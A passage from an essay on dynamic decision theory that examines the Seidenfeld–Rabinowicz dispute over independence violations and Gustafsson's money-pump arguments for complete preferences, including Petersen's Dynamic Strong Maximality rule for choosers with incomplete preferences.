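Anna's small tree is a case of the tree in step 1. The gamble plan and the cash plan differ at one node, where she is indifferent, and she likes staying out less than either. If step 1 is valid, she must be indifferent between the two plans at the start, but she isn't.

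Rabinowicz concludes that step 1 doesn't follow, at least if Anna uses splitting. Both plans are feasible, but she prefers the gamble plan, so it is the only acceptable one. She may take the money after E, but it doesn't follow that she may plan at the start to take it. Seidenfeld infers from the tie between the later options that either plan is acceptable, without allowing for the possibility that she prefers one of the plans at the start.

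Step 1 also fails if she randomises, but for another reason. She can't expect to complete either plan, so neither is feasible, and only feasible plans can be acceptable.

Liberalised feasibility makes step 1 valid, because both plans are weakly feasible, starting either one leads to the same prospect, and that prospect is better than nothing. But it also makes the ordering premise hard to defend. Suppose again that going down gives Anna an 11% chance of 650,000 dollars plus a little extra. While the gamble and the money are both available after E, she prefers to go up, and the cash plan is acceptable. Without the gamble, going up offers her only an 11% chance of 650,000 dollars, so she goes down, and the cash plan is no longer acceptable.

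This couldn't happen if Anna were choosing from one fixed ranking of plans, because removing one plan doesn't change the order of the others. If we had removed the money instead, the gamble plan would have stayed acceptable and become more attractive. So when a tree contains only one of the two plans, it matters which one, and dynamic substitution fails again.

Anna can still have a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, but the outcome she can expect from starting a plan depends on where else she might end up. Ordering is a reasonable premise if we value plans as though she were sure to complete them. However, liberalised feasibility was designed for someone who isn't sure she will.

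Each of these replies has a drawback. With splitting, Anna must let her plan settle a choice that her preferences leave open. With either of the other two, the mere availability of an option she would not mind taking later can make going up less attractive now. Someone who shares Seidenfeld's outlook may see this as another form of the incoherence he complained of. Rabinowicz has shown that Seidenfeld's proof doesn't establish that charge, but this doesn't show that preferences like Anna's are free of trouble.

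### The replies of 2000

Rabinowicz first argued in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* that the proof is invalid. Five years later, a single issue of *Theory and Decision* printed Seidenfeld's reply, a rejoinder from Rabinowicz and a further reply from Seidenfeld.

The new dispute was about the assumption that preferences are stable. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, considers someone who is indifferent between two lotteries, a and b, but strictly prefers an even chance of b or a third lottery to an even chance of a or that third lottery. Anna's preferences have this pattern, with different odds. He argues that if such a person uses backward induction, she can't remain indifferent between a and b at every choice node. His proof was meant only for people with stable preferences, so on this view it doesn't apply to Rabinowicz's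 counterexample.

Seidenfeld relies on tiebreak rules, which he considers necessary for revealing indifference even in a single choice. Tiebreaking matters here because, if Anna always gambles after adopting the gamble plan, an observer who sees only her choices after E might reasonably conclude that she prefers the gamble.

A plan-follower could answer with the small-improvement test. If we add ten dollars to the money, Anna takes the money even if she had planned to gamble. If we instead make the gamble ten dollars better, she gambles even if she had planned to take the money. Her plan affects her choice only when the two options are exactly tied, as we would expect if she were indifferent and needed some way to choose. This answer won't satisfy someone who counts every regular pattern of choice as a preference. But on that view no one could consistently follow a plan through a tie, because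 doing so would count as preferring the planned option.

Seidenfeld's objection also changes the case against Anna. The 1988 argument was that she is incoherent because she violates a principle that follows from her other commitments. If her indifference is bound to be unstable, that argument no longer applies to her, and Seidenfeld has to explain why the instability is itself a fault.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, sets out to meet the objection by clarifying what stability means. In his last contribution, Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, separates several comparisons that are easy to run together. A called-off act is one that takes effect only if a certain event happens. A constant act doesn't depend on the event. Applied to Anna's choice between the gamble and the money, the comparisons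 look like this:

| What Anna compares | When | Her attitude |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble if E happens, or the money if E happens (called-off acts) | At the start | Prefers the gamble |
| The gamble or the money outright (constant acts) | At the start | Indifferent |
| The gamble or the money, supposing that E has happened (hypothetical acts) | At the start | Indifferent |
| The gamble or the money outright | After E | Indifferent |

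A different assumption connects each pair of neighbouring rows. Independence connects Anna's attitude to the called-off acts with her attitude to the constant acts. If E has no value or disvalue in itself, her attitude to the constant acts carries over to the hypothetical ones. Stability then connects her present attitude to the hypothetical acts with her later attitude to the real ones. Anna can accept the assumptions about E and stability while rejecting independence. On this reading, her preferences are stable, and the only mismatch is between how she compares the called-off acts and how she compares the constant acts at the start.

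Seidenfeld argues that the mismatch is enough to produce an inconsistency. He constructs two called-off acts that are both acceptable in the same sequential decision, although the person strictly prefers one to the other. Liberalised feasibility gives a similar result in Anna's small tree, where both plans are acceptable, yet she would choose the gamble plan if she could have a robot carry it out. Splitting avoids this result in that tree because she rejects the cash plan at the start.

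The exchange therefore left open whether people who violate independence are incoherent, but it showed that we can't use a tie at a later node to judge plans at the start without some account of what the chooser will do at the tie. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) also identifies how to model such choices as the critical issue. It finds Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than earlier critics had, but considers how one might still resist it. Judging by these papers, a plan-follower has a good answer to the 1988 proof, but a pure sophisticate is in a weaker position because she must accept plans whose value depends on which tied alternatives are available.

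### Is it better to give up ordering?

Seidenfeld compared two ways of relaxing expected utility theory, one that gives up independence and one that gives up ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. According to the *Editors' Note* that introduced the 1988 discussion, he favoured giving up ordering. McClennen would have given up independence instead, and Hammond opposed weakening the theory at all.

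Seidenfeld defended this preference by arguing that giving up independence leads to a kind of dynamic incoherence in sequential choice that doesn't arise in the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which gives up ordering. The editors describe the comparison as one with Levi's specific proposal, so it doesn't show that every theory that allows incomplete preferences avoids this incoherence.

Giving up ordering also allows another explanation of choices like Anna's. Seidenfeld notes that such choices violate independence if we assume that choice reveals preference. But someone who takes a certain million over the gamble may not prefer it. She may be unable to rank the two and simply pick one. If she also can't rank the corresponding long shots, she can pick the one with the larger prize without violating independence. She would then make the same choices as Anna, whose preferences are complete,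 despite having incomplete preferences herself.

The drawbacks of this interpretation depend partly on what we require of people with gaps in their preferences. Dynamic substitution covers only options that the chooser likes equally, so it doesn't require Kay to treat the painting course and the six-day holiday as interchangeable. This is a good thing, because replacing the course with the six-day holiday would turn an acceptable plan into one in which she loses a day at the beach. But Kay can satisfy dynamic substitution and still lose that day.

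## How can incomplete preferences lead a chooser into a loss?

A gap does no harm in a single choice, but it can when one choice leads to another. Suppose Kay has booked the six-day beach holiday (A) and can exchange it for free. Let B be the painting course, A+ the seven-day holiday, and A− a five-day one. Kay prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but she has a gap between B and each of the three holidays.

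### The souring tree

The travel agent offers to exchange A for B. If Kay refuses, she keeps A and gets no further offers. If she accepts, the agent will offer next week to exchange B for A−. Kay knows all this in advance. The decision tree has the same shape as the one for her earlier choice between booking seven days at once and waiting a week. Gustafsson cites the philosopher Ruth Chang for this tree. A slightly worse version of an option is what Gustafsson calls a souring of it.

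If Kay accepts both exchanges, she takes a sure loss, because she gets five days at the beach when she could have kept six. If she ends up with A or B, she has lost nothing. The outcome depends on how she chooses.

A myopic Kay treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose she also follows a permissive rule, accepting any offer that isn't worse than what she holds. She accepts B, because it isn't worse than A, and then accepts A−, because it isn't worse than B. She never compares A− with A, because she no longer holds A when the agent offers her A−.

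She could instead make it a rule to trade only for something she prefers to what she holds. She doesn't prefer the course to her holiday (A), so she refuses the first offer and keeps A.

If Kay is purely sophisticated, she can't predict whether she will take B or A− next week, so she has to compare A with a course of action that may end in either. If she rules out only what she clearly likes less than A, she may accept the first offer, since it could leave her with B. She may then take A− next week and suffer the same loss as the permissive myopic chooser.

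This can still happen if Kay treats the two later moves as equally likely. Decision theorists sometimes represent a gap by several complete rankings, and count one option as preferred only if it is higher on every ranking. Suppose Kay has two such rankings. A is worth 10 and A− is worth 9 on both, but B is worth 0 on the first and 20 on the second. An even chance of B or A− is then worth 4.5 on the first and 14.5 on the second. A's value falls between these, so she has a gap between A and the gamble too, and may still accept the first offer.

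### The sweetening tree

In a variant of the case, if Kay exchanges A for B today, the agent will offer next week to exchange B for A+. She can turn her six days into seven by accepting both offers, so if she keeps A, she passes up a sure gain. If she accepts only the first offer and ends up with the course, she doesn't miss a gain, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B.

Kay does better here under the permissive rule. She accepts B, then A+, and gets her extra day without seeking it. Under the strict rule, she refuses B because she doesn't prefer it to A, so she is never offered A+. She ends up a day worse off, although the same rule saved her a day in the souring tree.

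The purely sophisticated Kay again can't predict whether she would take A+ or keep B next week. If she rules out only what she clearly likes less, she may keep A today, because she doesn't prefer B to it and can't count on taking A+. Yet keeping A looks like a mistake even to someone who can't predict her own choice. If she swaps A for B today, she won't end up with anything worse than A, whatever she does next week, and she may end up with something better.

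| How Kay chooses | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, permissive rule | Ends up with A−: a sure loss | Ends up with A+ |
| Myopic, strict rule | Keeps A | Keeps A: a missed gain |
| Purely sophisticated, rules out only what is clearly worse | May end up with A, B or A− | May end up with A, B or A+ |

In the bottom row, ending up with A− is a sure loss and keeping A in the sweetening tree is a missed gain.

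### Are these losses her preferences' fault?

Kay's preferences don't force these results, since she could refuse either offer in the souring tree and accept both in the sweetening tree. The permissive myopic chooser is certain to lose a day in the souring tree, but only because she always accepts an offer that isn't worse. Someone with the same preferences who usually kept what she had would usually avoid this loss.

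Gustafsson thinks that when Kay faces a gap, rationality doesn't, strictly speaking, permit either option, but neither is irrational. His argument depends only on neither being irrational.

Since the souring tree is non-forcing, someone who thinks preference gaps are rational can admit that Kay might lose a day, but add that she might equally well avoid the loss. An argument that rationality requires complete preferences has to show more than that such a loss is possible.

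### Why Kay should refuse the first exchange

Gustafsson's argument begins by closing off the loss in the souring tree. He argues that it is irrational for Kay to accept the first offer at all, in four steps:

1. Accepting both exchanges is an irrational series of choices, given that Kay knows the tree. She gives up a day at the beach and gets nothing for it.
2. If a person's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice.
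3. The second choice is not irrational. By separability, only what Kay can still get next week matters then, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. So if she accepts both offers, her mistake is accepting the first.
4. Whether today's choice is rational doesn't depend on what Kay will in fact do later. So accepting the first offer is irrational even if she would go on to refuse the second.

The second step is harder to deny than it may seem, because Kay can't choose a whole series at once. If rationality prohibited the series but none of the choices in it, the prohibition could not guide her choice at any point.

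Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample in 2012, using rankings like Kay's. Kay might exchange A for B because B is higher on one ranking, then exchange B for A− because A− is higher on the other. Neither exchange seems irrational on its own, but together they leave her with A−, which is below A on both rankings. Gustafsson objects that Kay chooses myopically in this example. Rabinowicz suggested in reply that she might look ahead but be wrongly confident that she will keep B. Gustafsson answers that the prohibition on making both exchanges still gives her no guidance at any moment.

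This answer defends the second step, but the revised example also casts doubt on the first. That step requires Kay to know the tree, but not what she will do in it. If she had good reason to expect that she would keep B, but then didn't, her loss looks more like bad luck than irrationality.

In the third step, Kay could try to shift the blame to her second choice. Next week she might reason that her first exchange must have been rational, and that it was rational only if she keeps the course, so she must keep it. Gustafsson finds this implausible because the six-day holiday is no longer available by then, and he thinks that having given it up is a sunk cost. He adds that if she ended up with five days, she would regret giving up the six days but would have no reason to regret turning down the course, since she doesn't prefer it to the five days.

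Suppose Kay always settles gaps by keeping what she already has, and she knows this about herself. She is then certain that if she accepts the course today, she will keep it next week. At the fourth step, Gustafsson's argument still implies that she must refuse, because none of its premises is about what she expects to do. He allows that this may seem puzzling, and he thinks it does because we are tempted to believe it would be irrational for her to break her rule next week. If that were true, the argument would fail at the third step, because the rule would give her a reason to keep B that doesn't come from the options still open to her.

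### A rule for cautious choosers

The conclusion that Kay must refuse the first offer applies to any tree with the same shape. Gustafsson also defends a more general rule, precautionary backward induction, though he thinks the argument for it is slightly less conclusive. To apply it, Kay lists the outcomes that each first move could lead to without any irrational choice later on. She must not choose move X over move Y if both of these conditions hold:

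- Some outcome of X is worse than some outcome of Y.
- No outcome of Y is worse than any outcome of X.

In the souring tree, accepting could lead to B or A−, and refusing leads to A. A− is worse than A, and A isn't worse than either B or A−, so Kay must refuse. In the sweetening tree, accepting could lead to B or A+, and refusing leads to A. A is worse than A+, and neither B nor A+ is worse than A, so she must accept.

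With this rule, a purely sophisticated Kay is safe in both trees. In the souring tree, she avoids a choice she can't trust herself to make well. In the sweetening tree, she goes ahead, and any option she takes next week is acceptable.

The rule can't help Kay if both first moves are risky. Let B− be the painting course with one lesson fewer, and suppose she has gaps between each version of the course and both A and A−. She must pick one of two travel agents today and choose from that agent's offers next week. One agent offers A− or B, and the other offers A or B−. Gustafsson, citing Hammond, calls such a tree the Dual-Souring Money Pump.

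If Kay goes to the first agent, she may take A− although she could have had A from the second. If she goes to the second agent, she may take B− although she could have had B from the first. Precaution doesn't rule out either agent, because each has an offer that is worse than one of the other's. So a purely sophisticated Kay can't guarantee that she will avoid a loss.

But this tree doesn't force Kay into a loss either, because she may take B from the first agent or A from the second. Gustafsson needs a tree in which Kay's preferences and the requirements of rationality together force her into a loss.

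### How caution becomes a trap

He constructs one from the precaution that protected Kay before. Let A−− be a four-day holiday, and suppose that her gap between beach and course is wide enough to include it. Kay starts with A again. The agent will make her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If Kay accepts | If Kay refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gets A− | Gets the second offer |
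| Second | Gets A−− | Gets the third offer |
| Third | Gets B | Gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Gets B− | Keeps A |

If she refuses everything, she keeps her six days. But a cautious, purely sophisticated Kay works backwards:

- **Fourth offer.** She has a gap between A and B−, so she might take either.
- **Third offer.** If she refuses, she could end up with B−, which is worse than B. She couldn't end up with anything better than B, because she doesn't prefer A to it. Precaution requires her to accept.
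- **Second offer.** Her choice is now in effect between A−− and B. She has a gap, so she might take either.
- **First offer.** If she refuses, she could end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which is no better. Precaution requires her to accept.

So Kay accepts the first offer and goes to the beach for five days. She gives up one day for certain to avoid the risk of giving up two. If rationality requires precaution, she has no rational alternative this time, so the tree is a forcing money pump. Gustafsson calls it the Precaution Money Pump.

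If small differences in money don't close the gaps in Kay's preferences, an exploiter can also repeat the scheme. Kay would then have to choose at the start between paying him a large sum to go away and facing a long series of these decision trees.

Gustafsson shows that this reasoning doesn't require Kay to trust her own rationality after an irrational choice, an assumption we questioned earlier. He supposes that she could reach the fourth offer without choosing irrationally. She could then trust her own rationality at every node, and the reasoning above would apply. But refusing the third offer is irrational by that reasoning, so she couldn't have reached the fourth offer without choosing irrationally. He repeats this argument for the third offer and then for the second, and gets a contradiction each time, so refusing the first offer is irrational.

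### What else the argument needs

The argument relies on Gustafsson's assumption that a gap survives small changes on both sides. This may not hold for a person who can't compare existing with never having existed, since it's hard to see what would count as a slightly worse way of never existing. Gustafsson replies that such cases don't matter if the theory covers only outcomes that could follow from some decision the person might face.

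He also has to show that a loss in one unusual tree reveals a fault in Kay's preferences, since she may never meet a travel agent like this one. His premise is roughly that rational preferences wouldn't force an otherwise rational person into a loss in any possible situation. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, acknowledge that this kind of inference needs support. Anyone who treats money pumps as a sign of irrationality also has to show that the preferences they recommend are immune to them, and to answer many other objections.

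Elga and Gustafsson's article is about people who care whether their evidence is ambiguous, such as a patient choosing between a well-studied treatment and an untried one. On some theories, including Levi's, such people have incomplete preferences. Elga and Gustafsson cite Gustafsson's book and his later article, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, for the claim that incomplete preferences make these people vulnerable to money pumps. They list the later article as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

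Gustafsson also uses money pumps to defend the other axioms of expected utility theory, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. If rationality doesn't require completeness, these arguments don't apply to Kay as they stand.

### Refusing to look back, or looking back on purpose

Kay can avoid the trap and lose no days by adopting a policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the souring tree, if she gives up A for B, she won't then take A−. In the four-offer tree, she can refuse A−, after which she won't take A−−. She can then accept B, or refuse it and keep A, since she won't take B− after refusing B.

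The policy would be a bad one if it sometimes made Kay act against her preferences, but in a tree with two choices it doesn't. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between C and D, and the policy rules out D because D is worse than X. This would make her act against her preferences only if she preferred D to C. But then C would also be worse than X, since strict preference is transitive. If Kay looks ahead, she won't turn down X when both outcomes of going on are worse.

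So the argument for completeness rests on the substantive assumption that a rational person doesn't let the options she has given up guide her later choices. Incomplete preferences alone don't guarantee a loss, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that they do. He lists this assumption, called separability, among his premises and defends it by arguing that a lost option is a sunk cost.

How well the policy answers his argument depends on the conclusion drawn from it. He concludes that it is irrational to have gaps. Someone who uses the policy to reject this conclusion has to explain why an option that Kay can no longer get should count for something, or else reject another of his premises. In debates about AI, people have instead concluded from money pumps that any sufficiently capable agent will in fact have complete preferences, because otherwise it will keep losing things it wants. The policy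 is a much more direct answer to this prediction. An agent that follows the policy keeps its gaps, never acts against its preferences and loses nothing in the souring tree. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, it doesn't matter to the prediction whether philosophers would call breaking it irrational.

### Does everyone with gaps play dominated strategies?

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would have given the chooser something she prefers. Some people take the sweetening tree to show that choosers with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies and would do better to fill those gaps. If Kay trades only for what she prefers, her strategy is dominated, because she keeps A when two exchanges would have given her A+. If she had a settled preference for B over A, she would have accepted the first offer.

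But this result is about the strict rule, not about gaps in preferences. If Kay looks ahead, she sees that A+ is available and doesn't settle for A. She can do this without any new preference, and even without knowing which option she will take next week. Avoiding a loss is harder in the souring tree, because once she has accepted the first offer, she must turn down A−.

Kay often won't know what offers are coming, as a defender of completeness may point out, but this weakens the charge against her. If she has no idea that the agent would offer her A+, keeping A is a mistake only in the sense that not buying the winning lottery ticket is a mistake. If she thinks there is an even chance of the second offer, she can compare keeping A with accepting B and perhaps trading it for A+. She may have no preference between the two, but keeping A no longer means passing up a *sure* gain, because the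 second offer may never come.

A myopic Kay also feels no pressure to change her preferences, since she never notices what she missed. But suppose a designer does notice, and can't give Kay foresight but can change her preferences before she starts trading. It seems that the designer should fill the gaps in her preferences so that she avoids dominated strategies.

How much this helps depends on which trees she will face. Suppose she has to pick A or B, and two trees are equally likely. In one, picking B lets her trade up to A+, and in the other, picking A lets her trade up to B+, an improved version of the course. She misses a sure gain if she picks A in the first tree or B in the second. If she picks A with probability p, her chance of missing the gain is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving her a preference for A or for B doesn't change it.

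If the first tree has a probability of 60 per cent and the second 40, the designer can help Kay somewhat by making her prefer B. She will then miss a gain only in the second tree, which is 40 per cent of the time. But she will also never take the six-day or the seven-day holiday when the course is on offer, although she used to regard them as no worse than the course. To make her miss gains less than 40 per cent of the time, the designer would have to let her foresee the later offers, and she can then avoid both mistakes even with the gaps in her preferences.

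## When does keeping to the plan make a chooser with incomplete preferences opportunistic?

A chooser with incomplete preferences who keeps to her plan is opportunistic in every finite tree without chance events, as long as she knows the tree and her strict preferences are transitive and stable. This includes the trees in which Kay failed to be opportunistic when she was sophisticated but didn't keep to a plan. If a chooser's strict preferences aren't transitive, keeping to her plan may not make her opportunistic, and she needs a stronger rule for choosing among plans.

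### The two exchanges again

Today, in both trees, Kay can exchange her six-day holiday (A) for the painting course (B). Next week she can exchange the course for a five-day holiday (A−) in the souring tree, and for a seven-day holiday (A+) in the sweetening tree.

As a plan-follower, Kay treats every plan in these trees as feasible. She has no preference between the course and any of the holidays, so next week she will have no positive reason to leave whichever plan she adopted. So today she can compare all the plans by their outcomes.

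| Plan | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the six days | A: acceptable | A: rejected, because she prefers A+ |
| Exchange once and keep the course | B: acceptable | B: acceptable |
| Exchange twice | A−: rejected, because she prefers A | A+: acceptable |

In the souring tree, she either makes no exchange or exchanges while planning to keep the course, and next week she does keep it. In the sweetening tree, she makes the first exchange and then does whatever she planned. In both trees, her outcome is maximal among all those in the tree.

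The sweetening tree also shows why splitting requires comparing the versions with each other. In the version where Kay keeps the course next week, she chooses between A and B today, and keeping A seems acceptable. She rejects A only when she compares it with A+, which she gets in the other version.

### She has to expect to keep to it

Suppose Kay keeps to her plans but has never noticed that she does. She has noticed that she tends to hang on to whatever she has, so in the sweetening tree she predicts that if she takes the course today, she will still have it after next week's offer. She therefore thinks she is choosing between A and B, and she may keep A. If she does, she breaks no plan, but she misses a day at the beach because she didn't realise she could plan to get it.

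The opposite mistake is to expect to keep to a plan and then not do it. Kay loses a day this way in the souring tree. She gives up A because she is confident that she will keep the course, and then she books five days at the beach.

| Kay's situation | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to plans and expects to | A or B | B or A+ |
| Keeps to plans, but predicts that she would end up with B | A or B | A or B: may miss a gain |
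| Expects to keep to plans, but may not | A, B or A−: may take a loss | B or A+ |

So neither half of plan-following is enough on its own.

### Trees with no safe first move

In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, one travel agent offers A− or B, and the other offers A or B−, a course with one lesson fewer than B. Precaution couldn't protect a purely sophisticated Kay in this case.

A plan-follower has four feasible plans in this tree. She rejects A− because she could have A, and B− because she could have B. That leaves going to the first agent for the course or to the second for the six days, and she can rely on herself to carry out either.

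She also escapes the Precaution Money Pump, in which Kay holds A (six days) and the agent offers her A−, then A−− (four days), then B (the course), then B−. The maximal outcomes are A and B, so she can plan to refuse every offer, or to refuse twice and then accept B. The cautious Kay got into trouble by guarding against B− at the fourth offer. A plan-follower who means to keep A will refuse B−, so she has nothing to guard against.

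Gustafsson would object that this violates separability, but the policy could protect her even if it is irrational to rely on a plan.

### Why no tree can catch her

We can prove that keeping to a plan protects Kay in every tree of this kind. Without chance events, each plan leads to exactly one outcome, so we can compare plans by comparing their outcomes.

Kay starts at the last choice nodes. At each one, she crosses out any outcome if she strictly prefers another one available there. She then moves back one node, pools the outcomes left on each branch, and applies the same rule. She repeats this until she reaches the start.

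This procedure still works if Kay crosses out an outcome before it has ruled out another. Suppose an outcome y would have ruled out x, which lies on another branch, but Kay has already crossed out y because she prefers some other outcome to it. If she crossed out that outcome too, she prefers yet another to it. Because her strict preferences are transitive, this chain can't loop, and because the tree is finite, it must end with an outcome that survives on y's branch. By transitivity, Kay prefers this outcome to x, so it rules out x in place of y.

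She also never crosses out an outcome that is maximal in the whole tree, since she strictly prefers no other outcome in the tree to it. So the outcomes left at the first node are exactly the maximal outcomes of the tree.

Economists call this property path independence. If M(S) stands for the maximal options in a set S, then for any two finite sets S and T:

M(S ∪ T) = M(M(S) ∪ M(T))

Kay finds the same maximal options whether comparing all the options at once or first reducing each branch to its own maximal options and then comparing those.

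Now suppose she picks one of the remaining outcomes and follows a plan to reach it. She doesn't strictly prefer any other outcome in the tree, so she never has a positive reason to deviate, and she gets the outcome she chose without needing willpower.

Path independence also holds for a purely sophisticated Kay, but it helps her less. She can work out which outcomes survive on each branch, but not which one she will get. In the souring tree, both B and A− survive next week's choice, and her earlier rejection of A− no longer affects what she may choose by then.

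### The same choice with two right answers

Kay can't do without a plan by always choosing the same way between B and A−, because the right choice depends on how she reached it.

In the souring tree, she has given up A. She should take the course (B), because five days at the beach (A−) would be worse than A. Now suppose she starts with B+, a course with an extra lesson, and can exchange it for next week's choice between B and A−. The maximal outcomes of this tree are B+ and A−. If she gives up B+, she should go to the beach for five days, because B would be worse than B+. Next week's options are the same in both trees, but to avoid losing a day or a lesson, she has to take the course in the first tree and go to the beach in the second.

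She could avoid both losses by always taking the course over the beach and knowing this about herself. In the second tree she would then keep B+, because she would foresee ending up with B. A habit like this protects her in every tree, since it amounts to ranking all her options with the courses at the top. But she would never go to the beach when a course was available, even though she doesn't prefer the courses, whereas with a plan she can still do either.

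### When strict preference isn't transitive

Transitivity did a lot of work in the proof. To see what happens without it, take an illustration in which Kay can compare holidays only if they are fairly similar:

- x is six days at the beach.
- z is the same holiday with one painting lesson included.
- w is the same holiday with a painting lesson every morning.

She prefers z to x because she likes having an extra lesson, and she prefers w to z for the same reason. But she can't rank w and x, because x is a rest and w is nearly a painting course. So her strict preferences are not transitive.

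These preferences are still Suzumura consistent, because they run from w to z to x without forming a cycle. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses this condition in place of transitivity and gives several reasons for doing so. Preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. Complete preferences that meet the condition are also transitive. Unlike Suzumura consistency, transitivity can require someone to rank options she can't compare. If Kay likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, transitivity requires her to like the first at least as much as the third.

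Suppose Kay can book x today or wait until next week, when she will choose between z and w. Working backwards, she sees that she would choose w next week, so she rules out z. That leaves x and w. She has no preference between them, so she may book x, although she prefers z to x and could have had z by waiting.

She missed a sure gain even though she predicted her later choice correctly and carried out her plan. She missed it because she crossed out z, and no other outcome, including w, could rule out x.

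Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that sophisticated choice with splitting doesn't guarantee opportunism for people with Suzumura-consistent preferences, even if they use a stricter test than maximality at each node. He attributes this to backward induction's local comparisons. An option can pass each of these and still fail when all the options in the tree are compared together.

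### Would it help her that she would never have taken z?

The sophisticated Anna defended herself against a similar charge by saying that she couldn't have completed the plan she passed over. Kay can say the same. If she had waited, she would have chosen w, so her real alternative to x was w, which she doesn't prefer to x.

That is all true, but it's a strange excuse. Anna had something to protect herself from, because she would have abandoned her plan for one she liked less at the start. But Kay is excusing herself for passing up an improvement, z, on the ground that she would have abandoned it for something she likes even better.

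If we remove w from next week's choice, Kay has to wait, because waiting would get her z. If we put w back, booking x becomes acceptable again. Strangely, then, adding w means that she no longer has to wait, even though she prefers w to everything else she could get by waiting.

I think Kay's preferences are more at fault here than sophisticated choice. Every complete and transitive ranking that agrees with her existing preferences puts w above x, so she can't complete her preferences any other way without changing one she already has. By contrast, she could come to prefer either the beach or the painting course without changing any other preference. Someone who thinks that strict preferences should be transitive can therefore take this tree to show a problem with intransitivity, and still recommend ordinary plan-following to people with incomplete preferences.

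Petersen's later article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, is also about transitive preferences. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it characterises the most permissive choice rule of a certain kind for someone whose preferences are "incomplete but transitive". The earlier paper is more ambitious because it is also meant to protect people like Kay in the last example.

### Strong maximality

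Orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people with incomplete preferences, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out. Anyone who thinks such preferences can be rational therefore has to supply a choice rule. Petersen starts from one by Richard Bradley called strong maximality. To apply it to a set of options, Kay takes these steps:

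1. She crosses out every option to which she strictly prefers another option in the set.
2. She crosses out every remaining option that she likes exactly as much as one she has already crossed out.
3. She repeats step 2 until there is nothing more to cross out.

She may choose anything that is left. An ordinary maximal chooser would stop after step 1.

Suppose Kay prefers seven days at the beach to six, and likes a weekend in Paris exactly as much as the six days, but can't rank Paris against the seven days. If all three are available, Paris and the seven days are both maximal. Strong maximality leaves only the seven days, on the idea that she shouldn't choose something just as bad as an option she has rejected, in this case the six days.

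If Kay's preferences are fully transitive, steps 2 and 3 never remove anything. She would then also prefer the seven days to Paris, and would have crossed out Paris in step 1. So the two rules give the same results for the souring and sweetening trees.

Bradley proved that strong maximality always leaves at least one option exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent. To see why consistency is enough, suppose Kay crosses out every option in a finite set. Then from any option we can follow a chain of ties, possibly of length zero, to an option that she likes strictly less than some other. We can do the same from that other option, and keep going. Because the set is finite, we eventually return to an option we have already visited. This completes a cycle of weak preferences with a strict one in it, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

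Conversely, suppose there is a cycle of this kind and Kay has to choose from the options in it. She crosses out the less preferred option at the strict step. Each option further along is either worse than the one before or tied with it, so she crosses it out as well, until none are left.

Strong maximality doesn't help Kay in the tree with x, z and w if she applies it only to the options that survive backward induction. It would allow only w next week and both x and w today, since there are no ties.

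### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's own rule adds a look at the past. According to Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), Kay may follow a plan at a node if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Now:** the plan is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node.
- **Before:** no other plan that passes the first test was previously more choiceworthy.

One plan was "more choiceworthy" than another if it was strongly maximal in the whole tree and the other wasn't, even if the chooser didn't prefer it to the other. If the rule required a preference, it would fail in the souring tree, because Kay has never preferred B to A−.

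Under DSM, Kay starts in that tree by comparing A, B and A−, and only A and B are strongly maximal. If she exchanges A for the course, then next week B and A− both pass the first test, because she has a gap between them. Of the two, only B was acceptable at the start, so A− fails the second test and she has to keep the course.

In the sweetening tree, only B and A+ are strongly maximal at the start, so Kay has to make the first exchange. Next week, both options pass both tests and she may take either, even if she made the first exchange in order to get A+ and has since changed her mind. A plan-follower in that position would have to make the second exchange. DSM gives Kay more freedom than plan-following does because it lets her switch between plans, provided they were acceptable at the start.

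If Kay's preferences are transitive, DSM lets her reach every maximal outcome in the tree. So any rule that also let her reach other outcomes would let her end up with something worse than she could have had.

The tree with x, z and w is no longer a problem either. When Kay works backwards to the start, she is still left with x and w, which she can't rank. The second condition then requires her to consider the whole tree, where w is strongly maximal and x isn't, because she prefers z to x. So she waits and chooses w. Here z counts against x even though Kay would never have chosen z. To get this result, Petersen gives up the idea that a sophisticated chooser may ignore plans she wouldn't carry out.

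DSM never requires Kay to choose against her preferences, since any plan she follows must pass the first test. But it sometimes leaves her with only one permissible option when she has no preference for it, as with the course in the souring tree. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley reaches a similar view from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. He argues that someone can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time, but that the link between what we prefer and what we may choose is subtler than people usually assume.

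### What DSM achieves without chance events

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers each of the usual kinds of chooser separately, because decision theorists disagree about which kind is rational. Its results below are for choosers with Suzumura-consistent preferences in trees without chance events.

| Chooser | How she judges options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong maximality | Unexploitable |
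| Naive | DSM | Opportunistic |
| Sophisticated, with splitting | Strong maximality | Not always opportunistic |
| Sophisticated, with splitting | DSM | Opportunistic |
| Resolute | Picks an acceptable plan at the start | Opportunistic |

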